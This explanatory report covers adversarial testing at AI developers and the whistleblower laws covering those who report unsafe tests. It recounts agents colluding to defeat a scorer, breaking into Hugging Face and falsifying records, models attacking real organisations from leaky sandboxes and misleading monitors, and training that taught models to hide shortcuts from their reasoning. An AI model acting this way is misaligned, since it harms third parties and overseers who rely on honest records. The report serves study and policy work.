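# Whistleblower protection and external assurance for adversarial testing inside AI developers

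## Adversarial testing inside AI companies and who can see it

In adversarial testing, an AI developer, or someone working for it, deliberately provokes failures in the developer's model. The term covers attacking the model's defences, measuring how much harm the model could help a person do, and training it further on the failures found. Adversarial testing matters most at frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Nearly all of it happens inside those companies, and the public learns about it mainly from documents the companies write.

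That makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the tests were sound or safe to run. Two possible remedies are whistleblower protection, which shields insiders who report a problem, and external assurance, in which outsiders examine the company's work.

### Attacks, measurements and training

Red teaming means attacking a model or its safeguards to find failures before others do. Security specialists have long tested computer networks this way. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* describes both this older practice and a newer one, in which the tester plays a hostile user who tries to make an AI system misbehave. In the newer sense, failures include dangerous answers as well as break-ins.

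OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model, GPT-Red, that the company trained to attack other models. OpenAI used it to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised against a simulated copy before it attacked the live machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

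A dangerous-capability evaluation assesses what a model can enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Even a perfectly obedient model can do badly on such an evaluation, because it may obey someone who intends harm.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises one such test. Anthropic gave contracted participants, in groups of eight to ten, up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and the difference in scores estimates "uplift", the extra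 help the model provides. The estimate is rough because the groups were small, but the Institute listed no such trial at any of the other six developers in its comparison.

In adversarial training, a developer trains a model on attacks or provoked failures so that it resists them later. OpenAI also used GPT-Red for this purpose, training it alongside a set of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it caused a genuine failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Without the second condition, a defender could score well by refusing to do anything. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training its GPT-5.6 models. One class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

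OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further gains with the next model. Resistance to indirect prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions planted in material such as a web page or an email, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, roughly an eighteenfold drop in failures. The card also includes results from Gray Swan, an outside testing company. Given 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for the previous model. The two figures don't conflict, since they come from different attacks and different ways of counting, but a reader who saw only the first would probably overestimate the model's resistance.

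### Why developers take the safeguards off

A publicly released model usually has several layers of protection. It is trained to refuse certain requests, and separate filters may screen its inputs and outputs. These protections make the model's abilities harder to measure, because testers can't tell from a refusal what it could have done. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that when outsiders can test only the commercial product, its guardrails can hide the full extent of the model's abilities.

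Developers keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has no safeguards, so that refusals don't lower its test scores. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic says refusals would have lowered the results of its red teaming, its uplift trials and some of its automated biology tests, so it took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only version. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes the effect on its conclusions was small.

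A second reason is that safeguards fail. If someone gets around them, what matters is the model's underlying ability. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls for tests before developers add safeguards, to expose the worst case, and again afterwards, to check whether the safeguards work under attack.

Adversarial testing inside an AI company requires staff to work with the most hazardous version of a model. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. GPT-Red poses a different hazard because it is designed to attack, and OpenAI keeps it separate from the models it releases. A sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model under test away from outside systems, is supposed to contain the danger. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026,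 OpenAI notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training.

Accounts differ on how well AI companies protect the models that their own staff use. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reported a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many instances "internal safeguards have not been deployed". OpenAI describes a stricter regime for GPT-6 Astra, with stronger access controls and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a run. It tightened this regime after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Both accounts could be true, of different companies or different months, but outsiders have little means of checking.

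### Who sees the work

The researchers who design the attacks and read the logs are closest to adversarial testing. Security staff look after the sandboxes and model files, and managers see the results when they decide whether to release a model.

People who aren't employees also take part in this testing. Anthropic hires crowd workers through data-work platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and brings in outside experts to test whether its models can help with biological and chemical weapons. It also engages external evaluators, who may test the model with its harmlessness training, without it, or both. Still, it ran the majority of the evaluations for Mythos 5.1 in-house. According to OpenAI's account of its external testing, the company has invited independent teams to test early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the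 company gathered feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, but they commented on real uses of the product rather than on how the company tests it.

Charnock and colleagues found that invited testers often get "black-box" access, which lets them send requests and read the answers but not inspect the model's inner workings. Testers also typically have days rather than weeks to test a model. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

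Knowledge of the testing is split among many people. A contractor may know that one attack worked without knowing whether anybody fixed the flaw. A manager may have read the summary but never opened a log. The person who notices something wrong could easily be someone who knows only part of the testing and has no say over the release.

### What reaches the public

The main public document is the system card, a technical report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models at once and discuss its security and other protections in more depth. In early 2026, Anthropic expected to publish one every three to six months. Developers disclose accidents in these documents or in separate notices. The system card for Mythos 5.1, for instance, reports that an outside partner saw the model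 exploit a weakness in a sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

AI companies publish some information that embarrasses them. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors, and OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes to its GPT-6 Astra card, including a correction to health scores after it found an error in the test set-up. But developers choose what to include. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, observes that most shared information about developers' practices was deliberately disclosed by the developers themselves.

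Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing a working attack method could cause harm. In the public version of its April 2026 risk report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed passages that it thought would help people misuse the model or would reveal commercial secrets. Its technical employees could read the full text, and it promised the same access to some external reviewers, whom it would ask whether the cuts were appropriate. This is more careful than cutting passages without such checks, but ordinary readers still have to trust that the cuts were appropriate.

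Other omissions are harder to defend on those grounds. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average was about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the fall may partly reflect changes in the indicators and the set of companies. The index also found that companies tended to publish the results of many evaluations but explained little about their methods and gave too little information for anyone else to repeat the tests. Practice varies, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with describing its test environment, its use of helpful-only models and its human baselines. But *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that company reports rarely included tests from both before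 and after safeguards were added.

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. They concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, and that Anthropic had reported declines in safety under a reassuring headline. One was a British finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic disclosed this figure but gave it too little emphasis. The researchers saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documents.

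Companies occasionally release a model without its own system card. A forum post of March 2026, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, pointed out that OpenAI had done this with GPT-5.4 Pro, and said its writers knew of no safety evaluations of the model. OpenAI may have run plenty, but outsiders can't tell from a missing card whether it did. An incomplete card leaves much the same uncertainty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

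### Two ways across the gap

Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protection as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against individuals, generally employees, who report wrongdoing inside an organisation. Its main advantage is that nobody has to negotiate access, because a red-teamer who watched an attack succeed already knows about it. That person may also be the only one willing to report it. But insiders can report only what they happen to see, they may misread it without the wider context, and the law protects only some people and some warnings.

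In external assurance, an assessor from outside the company examines it and states how far others can rely on its safety claims or practices. The assessor starts without the knowledge that insiders have. Brundage and colleagues propose a demanding form called frontier AI auditing, which rests on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Some other forms are much shallower. In an early trial of the idea in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. However, METR could vouch only for information that had reached it. An embedded assessor, who works inside the company for an extended period with access close to that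 of staff, is more likely to notice what is missing, but also starts without inside knowledge.

### Three invented cases

The people, companies and events in these cases are fictional.

In Case A, a contract red-teamer, who works for the developer but is not its employee, is assigned to attack a model without safeguards in a sandbox that is supposed to have no internet connection. During a routine session, the contractor requests an outside website and gets a live page, then tries again with the same result. As far as the contractor can tell, the model has not used the connection and nobody has been harmed. The company has broken no law.

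In Case B, an employee reviews the records of an adversarial training run. The developer wanted the model to resist attempts to make it break its rules, so an automated grader read the model's written reasoning and deducted points for any sign that it planned to break one. The employee finds that the model sometimes broke a rule, left the plan out of its written reasoning, and received the full reward. The training had therefore rewarded concealment as well as resistance. The company's published safety report includes the improved robustness score but omits this finding. The employee does not know whether anyone left it out deliberately.

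In Case C, an embedded assessor is several weeks into examining a developer's safeguards, and the company has supplied a file of red-team results. An employee who took part in the red teaming then tells the assessor in private that the company left out runs in which the attacks got past the safeguards. Nothing in the file would have revealed the omission. The employee has not raised the matter with a manager or a public authority, and the assessor does not yet know whether the omission was deliberate.

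## What makes adversarial testing unsafe

Adversarial testing tries to make a model behave badly, so a bad answer doesn't show that anyone ran the test badly. A red-teamer who gets a model to plan a break-in, on an isolated machine where nobody else can use the plan, has done the job. Testing becomes unsafe when the people running it expose anyone to harm, including the testers themselves and people whom a leaked attack method could hurt. It is also unsafe when they damage a model that others will rely on, or give a false picture of the results to people who need them.

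Under this definition, a practice can be unsafe even if it has not hurt anyone and nobody intends harm. The open connection in Case A, for example, is unsafe even if the model never uses it. But a practice is unsafe only if the people in charge could reasonably have checked something or acted differently, because otherwise every accident would count as misconduct.

### Alarming tests and dangerous ones

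Some sound tests look terrible in the logs. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers, including its own, to search for serious misbehaviour by AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps). It did so with a real incident in mind, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib, to make him change his mind after he rejected its code. If an agent does the same to a simulated volunteer, nobody is harmed and the developer learns something, but an employee who came across the logs without context could easily mistake the test for a scandal.

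So it matters a great deal whether the people a model interacts with during a test are real, and in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, some of them were. The institute switched off Claude Mythos 5's cybersecurity safeguards and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model told one real software maintainer "I don't think your warning is fair" while it was pushing malicious code.

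The institute had deliberately turned on internet access for that test, so no barrier failed. This was its normal practice at the time, and it has since stopped doing so. The test was unsafe because the institute chose to put a model without safeguards within reach of the public. The institute is a government body, so tests run by outsiders can also be unsafe.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent is given a known flaw in a program and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. On 8 July the company started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work in isolation.

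The benchmark's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which no attack could exploit the flaw in question. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident on OpenAI's premises for METR and the research organisation Redwood Research. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were mostly those with impossible tasks. They noticed one another while looking, and that evening one of them set up a message board. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it, and by 13 July about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

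The agents worked out the correct flags within hours. They didn't simply submit them, because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify anyone who had skipped the intended attack. They spent the next several days trying to defeat this check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built it, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night.

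The agents were fairly well organised. One acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but would help the group learn something about the scorer. Others recruited volunteers by pressuring agents near the end of their runs.

The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, because these might show how the scorer worked. They began trying to get in on 10 July. Early on 11 July one agent found a way, and by the afternoon the agents could run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and were moving deeper into its systems. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues found that of the 533 agents active on the board in this period, over 90% quickly joined the attack. In their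 written reasoning, the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, including those of the agents coordinating the attack, and the investigators didn't know why so many stopped at once. The break-in had also turned up little that helped the agents fool the scorer, and activity declined.

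Hugging Face suffered the most direct harm, an intrusion into the live systems that run its service. The agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems, obtaining administrator access to an internal tool towards the end of the period. About 7% of the agent records that the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries. The falsification was small in scale, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But people investigating a failed test depend on the same records. Then on 19 July, according to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

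OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, ten days after the agents got into Hugging Face. By the end of September a US Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing called "Rogue AI", at which METR's president testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In November California sued OpenAI over the attack.

OpenAI's own choices were partly to blame for what happened. Measuring a model's hacking ability is a legitimate aim, and nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another company. But OpenAI chose to run tens of thousands of persistent agents at once, some on impossible tasks, behind barriers that failed. There were also earlier signs. OpenAI set the outside investigation to cover events from 26 June so that it would include what the company regarded as precursor activity, and it has described still earlier incidents during training.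 If any employee noticed those signs at the time, a warning would have done the most good then.

### Sandboxes that nobody knew were open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company knowing.

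Claude Opus 4.7 did the worst damage. The made-up company it had to attack shared a name with a real one, and in four runs the model attacked the real one, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed, where it stayed up for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. The third model, an internal research version, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one of them, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

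A fourth incident, a break-in in January 2026, went unnoticed at Anthropic until August, when the company was assembling material for METR and found a set of records its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. When Anthropic notified the first three victims in July, the two it could reach hadn't detected anything themselves. A contractor like the one in Case A, who loaded a live web page and mentioned it, might have caught the problem before any of this happened.

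The account above is Anthropic's own, though METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic has already had to correct part of its account. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. It withdrew that explanation after a longer study, in which its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did little to change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whichever way let it continue its task.

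The open connection was still an avoidable failure of practice. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped find it sooner. The correction means that a company can't excuse an insecure sandbox by saying the model thought it was playing a game.

### Training that teaches concealment

Adversarial training poses a different danger, because a mistake can end up in the model itself. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it, often with the help of other models, to catch bad intentions. This works only while the written reasoning is related to what the model then does. If training penalises a model for writing about a forbidden shortcut, the model can earn more reward either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

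Google made this mistake in a training run described by Dragan and Popa (2026) in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% during training. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. But signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

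If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end as at the start. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the change, but it is only one comparison, and the run that showed the change was small.

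This was a near miss by the definition above, because the run wasn't part of any production model and nobody was relying on the model Google had damaged. Google also published the numbers. In Case B, the same error affects a production model that people rely on, and the numbers are not published.

A developer may not be able to tell at the time that something like this has happened. Cheng pointed out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant test didn't exist yet. A model can also mislead its overseers without hiding anything. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its incidents, the ones that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's persuasive argument that its surroundings were simulated.

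### Results that go missing

Outsiders rarely see a suppressed result, so the public examples are mostly of reports that came late or contained too little. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025 and published a key safety document only weeks later. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the document "meager" and "worrisome". People used the model for weeks without the information in that document, though this doesn't show that Google hid a bad result.

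Selective reporting can mislead an assessor even when every reported number is true. Suppose a developer attacks its own safeguards 1,000 times and succeeds 40 times, so the safeguards fail 4% of the time. If the developer leaves 30 of the successful attacks out of the file, the assessor sees 10 failures in 970 runs, or about 1%. Every record in the file is still genuine, which is the problem the assessor faces in Case C.

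Anthropic's July account of its incidents was also misleading, but for nearly the opposite reason. The company published it before finishing the analysis, and later admitted that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed. Treating this as misconduct would be a mistake, because a company that feared being wrong in public would wait longer to publish. An honest error becomes misreporting once people at the company know about it and don't correct it.

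### Dangerous information and the people who handle it

Adversarial testing regularly produces information hazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if disclosed. Examples include the details of a successful attack on a model and anything harmful the model produced during the test, such as a working method for breaking into a particular kind of system. Someone has to decide where to keep this material and who can read it.

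The nearest real example is a leak of access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had restricted because of its skill at cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, describes how unauthorised people got in. The example isn't an exact fit, since they gained the use of a model and not a written attack. In practice this may be worse, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can keep finding more.

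Keeping all records of attacks secret also has drawbacks, because other researchers can't study them. Anthropic released a lightly redacted record of the Mythos 5 attack for this reason, but withheld the records of the other incidents to protect the organisations involved. People could reasonably disagree about either choice. It would be hard to defend a company that never made such a choice and left working attacks in a folder that every contractor could open.

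Testing can also harm the testers. None of the incidents described so far injured a tester, so this example is hypothetical. A crowd worker signs up to test a chatbot and spends three weeks getting it to produce increasingly graphic descriptions of child abuse, with no warning beforehand, no option to switch tasks and nobody to talk to. The test is unsafe even though the model never leaves its sandbox, the results are accurate, and the developer fixes every flaw. The developer could have avoided most of the harm without spending much, and a crowd worker hired through a platform has little power to ask for better conditions.

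### Making a model worse on purpose

The definition has to account for research in which people deliberately try to do damage. In October 2026 Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that the model would pursue aims its developers didn't want. They let Claude practise against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

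In this project, an AI company instructed its own model to produce poisoned data and get better at slipping it past the company's defences. The researchers did the damage knowingly, to a small model that nobody would depend on, and then made their findings public. Even so, nearly every detail would sound like grounds for a report to an employee who stumbled on the project. A developer needs some way to find out whether its screening works, and this one does much less harm than waiting for an attacker to defeat the screening on a real product.

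Deliberately training flawed models is a well-established practice. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on deliberately insecure code could make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect under a range of other conditions in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which they presented at a leading machine learning conference. Researchers call such models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice. Anthropic has tested lie-detection methods on a collection of dishonest ones and has released an open-source replication of another flawed model.

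An insider judging whether a test is unsafe should therefore look mainly at where the model and the data could end up, not at the purpose of the research. The poisoned data from the October project was designed to pass a safety screen, and it did. If someone copied it into the training set for a commercial model, that screen wouldn't catch it, and data from a legitimate experiment would corrupt the model in the way the experiment was studying. Careless storage is therefore a much bigger problem for this data than for most research data.

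One test at Anthropic is harder to judge. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who researches emergent misalignment, recounted how the company trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. The model then attempted sabotage when the company had it do safety research in a real codebase. This result is far more convincing than one from a toy exercise, but whether the test was safe depends on what happened to the code. It exposed nobody if people expected sabotage and reviewed or discarded whatever the model wrote, but it would have been unsafe if some of that code had ended up unnoticed in a tool that the company uses to check other models.

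### What an insider can appeal to

Someone who thinks a test is unsafe needs to be able to name the standard it fails to meet. Law is the strongest standard where it applies, and laws against hacking, fraud and dangerous workplaces cover AI companies like any others. But many of the failures above, like the one in Case A, happen well before anyone breaks a law. Hacking offences also usually require intent, which is hard to prove when a company believed its agents were contained.

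Google has a Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for severe risks built around thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels. It also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google broke these commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. An employee could make a similar argument with better evidence from inside the company.

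These documents have gaps, however. A framework built around a model's capabilities may barely address a leaky sandbox or a missing test run. Cheng noted in late 2026 that Anthropic's published roadmap of safety priorities contained no goal for alignment. An employee with a complaint like the one in Case B might find nothing to cite in such a document.

Professional norms fill some of the gaps, and the incidents of 2026 changed them quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made after its break-ins, including requirements that outside partners must meet before running an unreleased model without its cybersecurity safeguards. In July, Anthropic had written that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", a sentence the contractor in Case A could quote in an email.

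A manager might still reply that experts disagree about how to test a model, and that without an agreed standard the employee is just offering an opinion. This is sometimes true. Live internet access makes a test both more realistic and more dangerous, and Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against danger. Until the summer of 2026, the UK institute normally allowed live access. A tester there who objected that spring would have been expressing an opinion, even though the objection was evidently sound.

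But an insider can often report that what the company said doesn't match what happened, without having to judge how much risk is acceptable. The contractor in Case A can report a live connection in a supposedly sealed sandbox, and the employee in Case C can report that some results are missing from the file. An investigator could check either claim directly, whatever the manager thinks about testing.

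This approach favours companies that promise little over careful ones that write everything down, because employees can hold a developer only to what it has said. A developer that never says whether its sandboxes are sealed breaks no commitment when one of them is open. Law or an outside body would have to set minimum standards for companies that stay vague.

Case B is the hardest of the three. Anyone can check the omission from the published report, but assessing the claim that the training rewarded concealment takes expertise, and specialists could disagree about how often a model has to hide something before it matters. The employee would do best to report what happened in the training runs separately from any judgement about what the model learned. The company could then still argue about how serious it is, but it would have to address those facts.

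## Which people and which warnings the law protects

An employee who reports only checkable facts can still lose their job for it unless the report is a protected disclosure, meaning that the law forbids punishing the person who made it. Whether a statute protects a report depends on who makes it, what it is about, and how much reason they have to believe it. A report that fails any of these tests gets no protection from that statute, even if it is true and important.

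No federal statute protects American private-sector whistleblowers by default, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food, and the states have their own rules. Courts also tend to forbid firings that violate a clearly established public policy, but even a lawyer may struggle to predict whether that protection will cover a given warning. California matters most for AI because most frontier developers have their headquarters there.

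### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code applies to employees in every industry. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*. The report must go to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem.

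*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), explains reasonable belief as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. An employee who is wrong is therefore still protected if the mistake was reasonable.

Section 1102.5 also applies when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for red-teamers. Ganz and Koch warn that under some other laws, an employer can argue that a safety researcher who reported a danger was merely doing their job. Section 1102.5 applies even if the employer already knows about the problem. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, a case about unpaid wages at a nightclub, the California Supreme Court in 2023 unanimously rejected a lower court's ruling that to "disclose" something means revealing something new. The employee in Case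 B could therefore complain to the manager who approved the safety report.

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects only employees, whom the code defines as people "employed by an employer", so it doesn't cover independent contractors. It also protects only reports of suspected violations of law, so someone who warns that a lawful test could kill people has no claim under it.

### What SB 53 added

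California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, narrows the second gap in two ways.

Less obviously, the law also makes more things illegal. A large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so breaking a safety promise that would only have been embarrassing in 2025 can now be unlawful. Any frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks its models pose, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Any employee can report violations of these duties under section 1102.5.

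SB 53 also protects some warnings about danger where nobody has broken a law, but only if a "covered employee" makes them. The Legislature defined this as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Nobody knows yet how many people that includes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that one kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's files that leads to loss of property, so a broad reading would include everyone in information security. A narrow reading would include only a few members of the safety team.

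The danger must be a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", and it must result from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
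- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI notes that the definition produces some odd results. A risk of 49 deaths is too small to qualify. A model that threatens hundreds of people through separate accidents may not qualify either, because no single incident meets the threshold. A model that a criminal directs to attack a power grid falls outside the definition, however many people would die, because a human is directing it. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, writes that an employee who had disclosed early on that some models contribute to psychotic episodes in users would probably have failed the test.

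The definition also does not specify how likely the harm must be. Suppose a covered employee thinks there is a 1% chance that a test will cause $2 billion of damage. The loss is large enough, but it is unclear whether a 1% chance is "material" until a court decides.

SB 53 applies only to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Once a company qualifies, its staff can also report dangers from its smaller general-purpose models. But an employee who doesn't know how much computing power went into the company's models can't be sure that SB 53 applies.

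SB 53 also sets different belief standards for reporting a concern and for protection from retaliation. It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, which a covered employee may use in "good faith", but its ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". LawAI observes that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, have their identity leak, and then have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them. The new protection for warnings of danger also omits section 1102.5's wording on job duties, which is awkward because the employees this protection covers are those whose job is to deal with such risks.

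### The bill in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792; House companion H.R.3460) would cover far more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It had not become law by July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) published AIWI's proposed amendments in a paper also titled *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

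The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at any company that pays them for work, and it sets no threshold of computing power. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. They would need to reasonably believe that they were reporting one of two things.

An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI "by theft or other means". An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

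Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to remove the words about failing to respond. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could point to any cosmetic response in its defence. Their reading of the text seems right, though the bill reduces the problem a little by protecting people who reasonably believe there was such a failure.

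They also object that the bill leaves out violations of state law. An employee's report that a company had broken SB 53 would count as reporting an "AI violation" only if the conduct also broke a federal law or amounted to a failure to respond to a danger.

### Europe, New York and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including self-employed contractors, subcontractors' staff, volunteers and job applicants. They are protected only if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. The Directive applies to breaches of EU law in listed areas, including likely future breaches and attempts to conceal breaches.

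Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report infringements of the Act. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set Article 87 to take effect on 2 August 2026. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems and didn't target whistleblowing.

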